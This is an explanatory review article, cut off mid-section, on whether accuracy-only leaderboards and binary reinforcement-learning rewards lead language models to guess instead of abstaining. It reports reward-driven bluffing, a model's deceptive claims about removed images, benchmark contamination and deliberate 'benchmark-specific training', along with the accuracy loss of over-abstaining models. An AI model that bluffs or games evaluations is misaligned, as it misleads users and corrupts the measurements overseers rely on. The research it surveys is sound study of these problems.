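# Whether public leaderboards steer developers' post-training choices about abstention

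## Abstention, how it is scored, and where training sets it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will answer almost any question, including ones whose answers they cannot reliably recall. Some of their answers are plausible but false, and researchers call these hallucinations. A model can also abstain, either by replying "I don't know" or by explaining that it is too unsure to give a name or a date. Abstention differs from a safety refusal, where the model may have the information but withholds it because the request looks harmful. The alternative to abstaining is guessing, which means giving a specific answer despite a low chance of being right.

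How often a model abstains depends heavily on what its developer does in post-training, the phase after the model has learned to predict text. Public leaderboards rank models by test scores or users' votes. The usual test score is accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, so an abstention counts the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring helps keep models guessing.

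The claim that public leaderboards discourage abstention is causal. It implies that developers would have trained models to abstain more if the rankings had scored abstention more favorably. The coexistence of accuracy-based leaderboards and models that guess is not enough to show this. Developers might have arrived at the same models without leaderboards, because a correct final answer is easy to reward automatically during training, or because users like confident replies and product teams measure what users like. Separating these explanations requires knowing how much a guess is worth under a given scoring rule and where in training that rule could affect a model.

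### What a guess is worth

Most popular benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) use binary grading, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including abstention. If a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering scores better on average whenever *p* is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday, where a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right and the correct guesses add up over thousands of questions.

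An error penalty changes the sum. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

and this is more than 0 only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 1 point the threshold is 1/2, so answering pays only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 3/4, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 9/10. The random birthday, worth 1/365 of a point under binary grading, loses almost a full point even at *L* = 1. Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect: if an abstention earns *c* points and a wrong answer earns 0, answering pays only when *p* is above *c*.

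Kalai and colleagues instead start with a confidence threshold *t* and use the formula to set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). (Their paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, where the formula gives 3.) They would also state the threshold in the question, making it an open rubric, because they argue that a hidden penalty gives the model no indication of how cautious to be. A policy that suits a penalty of 9 will do badly at a penalty of 1, so without a stated threshold, no single model can be best under every rule unless it is always correct.

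Results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how much can depend on the scoring rule. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two small reasoning models, o4-mini and its successor gpt-5-thinking-mini, without web access. The last four columns below give scores for the same results under different penalties, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | *L* = 0 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 9 |
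|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 | −212 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 | −651 |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, but it falls 47 points behind gpt-5-thinking-mini when each wrong answer loses 1 point (*L* = 1). Any penalty above 2/49 of a point, or about 0.04, puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead, because o4-mini gets two more questions right but 49 more wrong. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score 0 and beat both models at *L* = 1, so a penalised score is hard to interpret without the accuracy figure.

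The same system card gives a reason for caution about attributing abstention rates to leaderboards. OpenAI released three sizes of GPT-5 reasoning model together, into the same rankings. If every SimpleQA question not marked right or wrong counts as an abstention, the largest model abstained on about 5% of questions, the mini version on 52% and the smallest, nano, on 58%. Equal leaderboard pressure on all three cannot explain these differences. Leaderboards might still explain part of them if the pressure falls mostly on the flagship, whose rank attracts the most attention.

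### Kinds of leaderboard

A test-score leaderboard ranks models on a benchmark using that benchmark's grading rule, so it is usually easy to work out whether guessing scores better on average than abstaining. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that many leaderboards rely on one or two measures such as accuracy.

A composite index combines several benchmarks into one weighted score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a prominent one. Version 5.0.1 of that index covers nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories. The effect of an error penalty on the composite score depends on the weight of the test that applies it. According to Sebastian Raschka's breakdown of version 5.0, the factual test AA-Omniscience contributes 10% of the index for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination.

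Artificial Analysis defines "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, while the SimpleQA table in the system card divides wrong answers by all questions. By the Artificial Analysis definition, the SimpleQA rates are 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini. The full-size gpt-5-thinking got 55% of the questions right and 40% wrong, so it gave a wrong answer to 89% of the questions it did not answer correctly.

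A preference ranking is based on votes rather than an answer key. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. An abstention may win if the voter notices that the rival answer is false, but it will probably lose if the rival answer looks convincing. Changing how benchmarks grade errors would not affect this kind of ranking, so a developer who cared mainly about votes would have little reason to respond to such a change.

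### Where post-training changes abstention

The payoff calculation describes the best policy for a test-taker who knows the scoring rule, but it does not show that any model adopts that policy. A ranking published after a model's release cannot change that model, so an incentive to guess can affect a model only through what its developer does during training.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to imitate example answers. The examples can teach abstention directly. In one common recipe, which *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) reviews, researchers find the questions a model gets wrong, then fine-tune it to decline those and answer the rest.

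Fine-tuning can also teach a model to guess without anyone intending it. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen 3 4B, on three versions of one dataset. Each version had 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals, but the versions differed in the share of factual claims in the ordinary answers that the model could recall before fine-tuning. They then asked for biographies of 500 people. The model declined 214 times after training on only claims it could recall, 13 times when it could not recall half the claims, and 4 times when it could recall none. Since the number of refusals in the training data was constant, the content of the other answers is the likely cause. However, the answers in the last version contained fewer claims on average, and the experiment covers one model and one dataset. Even so, this is a way to produce a model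 that guesses without any leaderboard or reward.

Preference training often comes next. People, or a model standing in for them, compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Some developers first train a separate reward model on human comparisons and use its scores. Others use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. Abstention falls if the judges prefer a confident answer to an honest "I'm not sure", and rises, sometimes too far, if the pairs favour abstaining. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for systems that answer with the help of retrieved documents, includes a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers used preference training to make it abstain when the documents lacked an answer. Its rate of correct abstention was 89.3%, compared with 35.7% for the model it started from. But its answer accuracy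 was only 22.7%, compared with 49.1%, and it attempted fewer than half of the answerable questions, so whether a developer judged it a success would depend on which measure they used.

Results also vary between models. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) applied DPO to models that read images as well as text. On the same test, the refusal rates were 31.1% and 40.4% for two sizes of one model and 88.7% for another. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, developers often skip preference training in work on reasoning and agents, where a program can check the result directly.

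That kind of work relies on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The calculation for test scores applies almost unchanged, with reward in place of points. A binary reward gives credit only for a correct final answer, so a wrong answer and an abstention score the same. A ternary reward assigns separate values to correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The earlier stages of training matter too, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that a model already sometimes produces. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) therefore tests a ternary reward both on its own and after fine-tuning on medical exam questions, some of them with "I don't know" as the target answer.

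OpenAI did something similar on a larger scale, giving gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it could not complete them. When testers asked about images they had removed, OpenAI classed 9% of gpt-5-thinking's responses as deceptive, compared with 87% for the earlier o3.

Outsiders cannot see what each training stage contributed to most commercial models, but the Allen Institute for AI published the intermediate versions of two model families, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. On the 500 biographies, Becker and colleagues counted 9 refusals from Olmo 3 7B after fine-tuning, 200 after preference training and 229 after reinforcement learning. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which pools 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline or query, found that Tülu 3's abstention mostly improved through fine-tuning and preference training, then got worse after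 reinforcement learning on mathematics and instruction-following tasks with checkable answers. The two results may not conflict, since failing to recall an obscure person's life is a different problem from noticing that a question lacks a key detail. Together, they show that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards does not always suppress abstention.

The last step, checkpoint selection, involves no training. A developer chooses among several candidate versions of a model, usually by their scores on a set of evaluations. This choice can undo earlier work on abstention. If o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini had been candidates for the same release, and the developer had chosen by SimpleQA accuracy, it would have picked o4-mini, which almost never abstains.

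### From a ranking to a trained model

A leaderboard could influence these stages in three ways. The most direct is through training data, when a model trains on a benchmark's questions or others in the same format. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calls the deliberate form of this "benchmark-specific training" and treats it as a budgeting problem in which the developer chooses which test datasets to train on, each at some cost, to make its model rank first.

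It also happens by accident. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Olmo 3 models, reports that public datasets the team had gathered for midtraining, a stage between the main pretraining run and post-training, contained complete validation or test sets. The team had to delete more than 60,000 examples to remove the overlap with one benchmark, DROP. The leaks did not always raise scores. The data also contained all of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the model did better on that test when trained without it.

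For abstention, the format of benchmark questions may matter more than the leaked answers. The questions nearly always have an answer, so training examples modelled on them will seldom end in "I don't know". Many also ask for obscure facts, and in the Qwen experiment, training on facts the model could not recall almost eliminated refusals.

Scores can also determine which training recipe or checkpoint developers keep. *Olmo 3* describes both kinds of choice in detail. To choose fine-tuning data for its reasoning models, the team took a small base mixture, added up to 100,000 examples from one category at a time, and checked the effect on benchmark results. To choose a checkpoint, it trained at several learning rates, picked the best candidates by its evaluation suite, and then tried them on a list of informal "vibe-test" questions. Most of the suite consists of public benchmarks that measure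 accuracy or pass rates, where an abstention scores zero. Selecting data and checkpoints this way can favour guessing even if nobody on the team intends it.

Public leaderboards are the cause only if the team chose the tests in its own suite, or their scoring, because the leaderboards use them. A developer who simply found accuracy convenient to measure would have made the same choices anyway.

The remaining route is prestige. A high rank can bring customers, press coverage and recruits, so managers may put staff and money into raising the rank at the expense of work on abstention. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues that the signal that would select for abstention is missing exactly where model releases are ranked. He also grants that post-training for honesty has narrowed the gap in deployed models, which suggests that some developers worked on the problem without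 a ranking to reward them. Prestige is the hardest of the three routes to trace because technical reports describe datasets and training runs but seldom mention budgets. The evidence has to come from what developers say about their priorities and what they do when a ranking changes its rules.

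## The case that leaderboards teach models to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 preprint by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, makes the fullest argument for blaming leaderboards. *Nature* published a later version with a new experiment in April 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations*. The researchers argue that pretraining leaves every model with some errors and that later training could turn many of these into abstentions, but that developers have little reason to do this while accuracy decides how models rank.

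### From pretraining to test-taking

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, produces errors even if the text contains none. Kalai and colleagues show this by comparing writing an answer with the seemingly easier job of judging whether a given answer is valid. Any language model can act as a judge by accepting answers to which it assigns a high enough probability. Its error rate when writing answers is at least roughly twice its error rate when judging them. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

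This bound applies to models that still closely imitate their training text, and post-training can move a model away from that. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. They also reprint a chart from OpenAI's GPT-4 report showing that the pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, and that reinforcement learning weakened the match. So a pretrained model may already have much of the information it needs to abstain well, and the difficulty is getting it to use it.

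The preprint compares models to students who bluff in exams because a blank answer earns no marks. People later learn outside school that a confident mistake can have bad consequences, but developers still test models mostly with exams. Most of those exams use binary grading, which favours guessing. Web search does not remove the incentive, since guessing still improves a model's expected score whenever the search fails to settle the question.

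The argument depends on developers responding to how tests are scored when they train their models. In its summary of the preprint, OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but argues that accuracy-only scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess.

### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common binary grading is. Two of the leaderboards, Stanford's HELM Capabilities and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, combine tests from elsewhere. The Hugging Face leaderboard covered open models and stopped being updated in 2025. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each rank models on a single benchmark of their own.

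| Benchmark | Leaderboard | Scoring | Credit for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | HELM, Open LLM | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| MMLU-Pro | HELM, Open LLM | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| IFEval | HELM, Open LLM | Checks that the reply follows instructions | None |
| Omni-MATH | HELM | Match with the reference answer | None |
| WildBench | HELM | Ten-point rubric | Partial |
| BBH | Open LLM | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
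| MATH (hardest level) | Open LLM | Match with the reference answer | None |
| MuSR | Open LLM | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| SWE-bench | Its own | Code passes tests | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Its own | Multiple choice or match with the reference answer | None |

Nine of the ten benchmarks use binary grading and give no credit for abstaining. Even WildBench, which uses real users' requests, may score an honest "I don't know" below a partly false answer. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations.

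Several of these tests also use another language model to grade answers, and such graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. A model that bluffs can therefore score higher than its chance of being right would suggest.

Ravikumar found the same pattern in four older benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. On the first two, a random choice among four options scores a quarter of a point on average, while declining scores nothing. He also cites an audit by Gema and colleagues that found errors in 6.49% of MMLU's questions. A model that sensibly declines to answer a faulty question scores zero, the same as one that answers wrongly.

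The pattern is consistent, but the sample is small and the tests do not all reward guessing equally. A blind guess has a real chance of being right on a multiple-choice question but almost none on SWE-bench, where the model must repair software well enough to pass a set of tests. A model therefore loses very little by declining a hopeless SWE-bench task. IFEval mostly checks whether text meets formal conditions, such as a minimum length or no commas, so a model has little to be unsure about. "Nine of ten" is a fair count of scoring rules, but it overstates how many of these tests strongly encourage inventing facts. The survey also leaves out preference rankings.

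### Why one more hallucination test may not help

Kalai and colleagues think the existing tests would outweigh a good new test for hallucination. They contrast hallucination with the overuse of "Certainly" at the start of a reply, which one test can correct because dropping the word doesn't significantly affect a model's other scores. But a model that abstains more often to improve its hallucination score loses points on every test that counts a blank as a failure.

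Suppose a developer averages ten equally weighted tests, and a model is unsure about a fifth of the questions on each, with a one-in-four chance of guessing right. Guessing adds 5 points out of 100 on each of nine tests with binary grading. On the tenth test, which deducts 1 point per error, guessing lowers the score by 10 points. The model's average is still 3.5 points higher than if it had abstained when unsure.

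The cautious model would win if the tenth test deducted more than 3⅓ points per error, or if the developer gave that test more than a third of the total weight. So the problem Kalai and colleagues describe depends on how developers weight their tests. A company that cared a great deal about hallucination could let a single test outweigh the rest, regardless of the public rankings.

The preprint quotes the 2025 AI Index, Stanford's yearly survey of the field, as evidence that hallucination tests have little influence. The survey found that such benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction". Its chapter on the subject, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), names HaluEval and TruthfulQA as early tests that were not widely adopted, but adds that newer ones, including SimpleQA, had emerged. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) found that almost all leading developers reported results on capability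 tests such as MMLU and SWE-bench, while reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks remained sparse. Those benchmarks cover much more than hallucination, so this finding supports the preprint's claim only indirectly.

SimpleQA shows that a test can record abstention without changing how people rank models. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the test, grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and describes an ideal model as one that does not attempt questions when it lacks confidence. But anyone can take the accuracy figure and ignore whether the remaining questions were answered incorrectly or not attempted. According to OpenAI, people usually do this when they average results across dozens of evaluations.

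Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence differs from how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues do not accept this as a measure of hallucination. A model that gave the user only false answers, each with a stated confidence of 0%, would have a perfect calibration score.

### Putting the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues therefore want to build their open rubrics into the main benchmarks. A confidence threshold of zero would reproduce today's scoring, and the instruction to the model could then be to make its best guess. The idea has precedents in human exams. India's JEE, NEET and GATE deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and they announce the rule in advance.

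Earlier hallucination tests also used penalties, but mostly without telling the model. People can dispute how large a hidden penalty should be, but an announced one can be somewhat arbitrary, or even random, and still be fair, because a model can adjust to it. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration. A tester can check it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing accuracy and error rates.

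Open rubrics are attractive to developers who worry about rank, because one model could do well under every scoring rule. But ordinary users do not attach a scoring rule to their questions, so a developer could train a model to be careful whenever a rubric appears without changing its everyday behaviour. Open rubrics would then improve the rankings without doing much for users, unless testers also checked the model's answers to questions without a rubric.

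### The two-answer experiment

The *Nature* article tests how a simple method for reducing hallucinations fares under accuracy scoring. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the code, the researchers put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and an older model, GPT-4.1, graded the replies. Each model answered once in the baseline condition and twice in the mitigation. If the two answers agreed, the answer stood, and if they differed, the reply became "I don't know". The reasoning is that a model that knows a fact will usually repeat it, while one that is guessing will often give a different answer.

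The researchers scored both versions with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer, under a closed and an open rubric. Under the closed rubric, the model saw only the question, so the researchers could collect one set of answers and rescore it at each penalty. Under the open rubric, the prompt stated the scoring rule, so the model could adapt its answers to it.

The mitigation reduced accuracy for all four models, in one case from 0.71 to 0.61. Anyone ranking models by accuracy would see only that loss. Scores rose once the prompt stated the rubric, which fits the proposal that a different scoring rule would reward more cautious behaviour.

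The mitigation could not have raised accuracy. If a model gives the right answer to a question with probability *q* each time, it gives it twice in a row with probability *q*², which cannot be larger than *q*. The mitigation therefore lowers expected accuracy on that question by *q*(1 − *q*). The experiment measures this loss on real models, and ten points is a large one, because the model lost about one in seven of its correct answers.

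Requiring two matching answers also reduces wrong answers. A model might give the right date 60% of the time and one wrong date 40% of the time. If it answers twice and abstains when the answers differ, it is right 36% of the time, wrong 16% of the time, and abstains 48% of the time. Accuracy and errors both fall by 24 points. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over four dates, errors would fall by 36 points, to 4%. If the model gave the same false date every time, its errors would not fall.

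If a model always gives an answer, the mitigation removes at least as many errors as correct answers. With a penalty of 1 point per error, it therefore doesn't lower the expected score, and with any larger penalty it raises the expected score wherever the model's answers vary. This isn't guaranteed if the model already abstains on some attempts, because the second attempt may then replace a correct answer with a blank.

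At the higher penalties, always abstaining would have scored better, since it earns 0. A model with an accuracy of 0.71 scores above zero at a penalty of 3 only if it gets fewer than about 24% of the questions wrong. At a penalty of 9, the limit is about 8%. The model doesn't answer 29% of the questions correctly, so to stay under that limit it would have to abstain on at least 21% of them, while abstaining on almost none of the questions it would otherwise have got right.

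A rise in score at high penalties is hard to interpret, because a model can gain points by abstaining at random. Suppose a model gets 71% of questions right and 29% wrong. At a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, it scores −190 points per 100 questions. If it abstained on a random half of them, it would score −95 on average, without judging which answers to trust.

### From scores to developers' choices

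The experiment shows that an accuracy ranking would put the mitigated models below the originals, but not that any developer turned down the mitigation for that reason. The researchers queried finished models from outside, so the experiment doesn't reveal which alternatives Google, OpenAI, xAI or Anthropic had considered during training.

A developer could also reject the method for reasons unrelated to leaderboards. Answering everything twice roughly doubles the cost of running a model, and users may have to wait longer. Cost matters with models of this kind. The guide reports that the experiment cost $2,778.56, including $949.52 for Grok 4. Some users would also notice that they no longer received some correct answers.

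The *Nature* article describes benchmark scores as "effectively optimized throughout LLM development". If so, a scoring rule that favours guessing would shape training at many points, including decisions that nobody thinks are about abstention. The preprint's evidence for this influence is a record of the benchmark results that companies publish. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro gave results for GPQA, MMLU, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI had published scores on those tests and on IFEval and MATH.

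Published scores show that companies want to be seen doing well on these tests. But a company could choose its training methods for other reasons and run the tests only after finishing the model, because customers expect them. To find out whether the tests influenced training, one would need to know which versions of the model the company compared and what it gave up to gain a few points. Kalai, Nachum and Zhang worked at a company that makes such decisions, but the preprint doesn't cite any of those decisions.

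The preprint and OpenAI's summary of it make a more modest claim in places. The preprint's introduction says that optimising models for these benchmarks "may therefore foster hallucinations", and the summary calls accuracy-only scoreboards one reason why hallucinations persist. The evidence fits this claim better, because it supports the existence of an incentive but does not show how strongly developers respond to it.

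OpenAI's favourite example is gpt-5-thinking-mini, which it released even though the model's SimpleQA accuracy was two points below o4-mini's, so a lower accuracy score does not always stop a developer from releasing a more cautious model. However, two points is a much smaller drop than ten, and OpenAI may have judged that few people would notice.

The same summary suggests another explanation for the high abstention rates of OpenAI's smaller models. A small model that knows no Māori can easily recognize that it should not answer a question in that language, while a model that knows a little has to judge how likely its answer is to be right. This could explain some of the gap between the small GPT-5 models and the largest one, even if leaderboard pressure affected them all equally. But the example is only an illustration, and OpenAI does not measure how much of the gap it explains.

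### Objections from critics

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account altogether and attribute hallucination to the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. In their view, a transformer learns associations between pieces of text and has no internal record of where its knowledge ends. Where its training data are thin, it produces whatever fits the pattern. Rewards can change the style of its output but cannot enable it to detect that an answer has no basis.

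Their main evidence is a system they call a Licensing Oracle, an external program that checks a model's claims against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain when a claim fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests. This shows that an external check can work where a suitable store of facts exists, but it does not rule out achieving much of the same effect through training.

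gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of SimpleQA, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a transformer has no way to withhold an answer. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce "I don't know", but they regard the phrase as another text pattern unconnected to knowledge. The preprint had already cited research against this view, showing that a model's internal activations and its answers to questions about its own certainty help predict whether it is right. The preprint's theory of pretraining errors also does not depend on the model being a transformer, and it treats those errors as inevitable only before post-training.

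The objection still raises a doubt about whether models would abstain on the right questions. A model could learn to say "I don't know" to questions that only look difficult and keep inventing answers to those that look easy. Better scoring alone would not prevent this, but a test that penalizes errors would expose it. Even a correct account of where false answers come from would not explain why one developer trains a model to abstain on half the questions and another on hardly any.

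Ravikumar agrees with Kalai and colleagues that benchmarks need to change, but says this alone is not enough. He would have leaderboards report how often each model answers correctly, answers incorrectly and abstains, along with measures of calibration. He would also compare models of similar capability, so that a weak model that abstains often is not held to the same standard as a strong one.

He distinguishes the training reward from the choice among finished models and from a company's product design decisions. New scoring rules directly affect the choice among models. They would not determine how cautious to make a medical or legal product, in which a false answer may do far more harm than no answer. They would change the training reward only where a benchmark also serves as training data, as GSM8K has in reinforcement learning for mathematics.

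## The case that binary training rewards matter more

Reinforcement learning also scores a model's answers, but unlike a leaderboard, it uses those scores to change the model directly. A binary reward, which gives credit only for a correct final answer, can teach a model to guess even if nobody ever ranks it. Leaderboards would then matter only if they influenced which rewards developers chose. Almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning uses binary rewards, according to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026).

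### How a binary reward suppresses abstention

A binary reward favours guessing for the same reason that binary grading does. If a model attempts a question with probability *a*, and an attempt is right with probability *q*, its average reward is *a* × *q*, so attempting more often raises its reward. A model that abstains half the time and is right on one attempt in ten averages 0.05. If it stopped abstaining, it would average 0.10, but its rate of wrong answers would rise from 45% to 90%.

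The training algorithm finds this improvement by trial and error. A widely used one is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues describe in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, a study from Amazon's AI laboratory. The model writes several replies to the same question, and a grader gives each one a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes the model more likely to produce the replies that scored above average and less likely to produce those that scored below.

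For example, a group of eight replies might contain one right answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions. The average reward is 1/8. The right answer gets about +2.6, and each of the other seven replies gets about −0.4, so training discourages the two abstentions exactly as much as the five wrong answers. If none of the eight replies is right, every reward equals the average and the group has no effect. This reward can therefore discourage abstention or leave it unchanged, but can never reinforce it. It can discourage abstention even when the model is rarely right. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of being right, eight attempts will include at least one right answer about 57% of the time.

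Training also makes wrong answers less likely, which partly offsets the harm on the training questions because the model learns the right answers. Those answers help little on new questions, but a stronger tendency to attempt an answer may carry over. If it does, the harm should be greatest on questions unlike the training data.

The mechanism has limits. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, the average push towards attempting is proportional to *q* × *a* × (1 − *a*). This is close to zero if the model hardly ever abstains on the training questions, since there are almost no abstentions to discourage. Some versions of the algorithm penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point, which could protect abstention learned earlier. Neither Damani and colleagues nor Yaldiz and colleagues used this penalty, and researchers now commonly leave it out.

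### Confidence after training with binary rewards

Damani and colleagues tested how binary rewards affect a model's confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, separately on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and on 15,000 mathematics problems from the Big-Math collection. In the HotpotQA experiment, they removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. A correct guess still earned full reward when both paragraphs were missing.

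They then asked the model to give a numerical confidence with each answer. The table shows calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, where zero is ideal.

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 0.40 | 0.46 |
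| Big-Math | Three mathematics datasets | 56.1% | 72.9% | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Big-Math | Five other datasets | 47.8% | 52.5% | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Calibration got worse only on datasets unlike the training data. On similar datasets it improved, but mainly because the model became more accurate. After HotpotQA training, the model was right 63% of the time and its calibration error was 0.37, the same error it would have had if it had claimed to be certain of every answer. Its stated confidence also did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it was no use for deciding when to abstain.

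The same paper has evidence that the reward was responsible. Damani and colleagues trained another copy of the model with a reward that also subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Its accuracy on HotpotQA was almost the same, at 62.1%, but its calibration error was 0.03 there and 0.21 on the six other datasets. However, the binary reward may have done some of its damage to how the model reports confidence. When the researchers prompted the binary-reward model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number, its calibration error on the other datasets fell from 0.46 to 0.39, about where it had been before training.

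Yaldiz and colleagues reached a milder conclusion. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples of either commonsense questions or content moderation. They used either GRPO with a binary reward or supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the token containing its final choice. The results for the smallest and largest models on the commonsense test, CommonsenseQA, were as follows, with calibration error in percentage points.

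| Version | 1.7B accuracy | 1.7B calibration error | 8B accuracy | 8B calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.5% | 29.9 | 80.5% | 16.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.6% | 7.4 | 81.3% | 6.0 |
| GRPO | 73.7% | 24.4 | 83.8% | 14.8 |

GRPO gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning but left the models far more overconfident. The models were already overconfident before GRPO, however, and their calibration error was lower afterward for all three models on all four test sets, including two they had not trained on. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to higher accuracy, because the confidence scores stayed close to 100%.

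They also looked for the cause. They sampled 64 replies per question from the untrained models, and in between 94.6% and 99.9% of the replies, the final choice had a probability above 0.99. When they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that supported a different answer, the model switched its answer at least 92% of the time and was usually just as confident in the new one. The final token evidently reflects the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability indicates little about whether that conclusion is true. This also makes the comparison with fine-tuning less clear, since the fine-tuned models answered without reasoning first.

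Both studies measured confidence rather than abstention. A model's calibration doesn't determine whether it declines questions or which ones it declines.

### Refusals lost in mathematics training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) ran a more direct test in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four open models, three from the Qwen2.5 family and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. They then measured how often the models gave that reply on three sets of unanswerable questions. Two sets contained mathematics problems with missing information or other flaws, and the third contained factual questions with no known answer, such as where all aliens are located.

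Refusals fell for every model on every set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of the unanswerable problems in one of the mathematics sets before training and 8% afterwards. Across the four models and three sets, the refusal rate after training was below 10% in eleven of twelve cases and 16% in the other. The models had seldom declined even before training.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which "I don't know" earned the reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had stopped abstaining when training never rewarded it, now declined 85% of the problems in the same set, while its accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, fell from 90% to 85%. The reward was still either 1 or 0, and abstaining on an answerable problem still earned nothing. This complicates the case against binary rewards, because the choice of training questions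 also affected how often the model abstained.

It is less certain whether the models learned to judge their own knowledge. After the change, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of the unanswerable factual questions, even though all its new training examples were mathematical. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that it learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But the answerable questions in their tests were all mathematical too, so the results do not show whether it also started to decline factual questions it could answer.

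AbstentionBench similarly found that Tülu 3 abstained less well after reinforcement learning. Its broader finding, as Damani and colleagues summarise it, is that training for reasoning often makes abstention worse. Like the Hallucination Tax study, it mostly concerns questions that nobody could answer as posed, not facts that a model has failed to recall.

### Abstention at each stage of training

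The most detailed evidence on ordinary factual questions comes from *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, November 2026). Moon tested four families of small open models whose developers had released the versions produced by supervised fine-tuning and preference training as well as the final model. The last stage of post-training was reinforcement learning with checkable rewards for Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, and a merge of earlier versions for SmolLM3.

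Moon gave each model 1,000 short questions, half from the quiz collection TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which covers famous and obscure subjects. The instructions were to abstain if the model's chance of being right was below 75%. Moon also measured overconfidence on a separate multiple-choice test by subtracting each model's accuracy from the average probability it gave to its chosen option.

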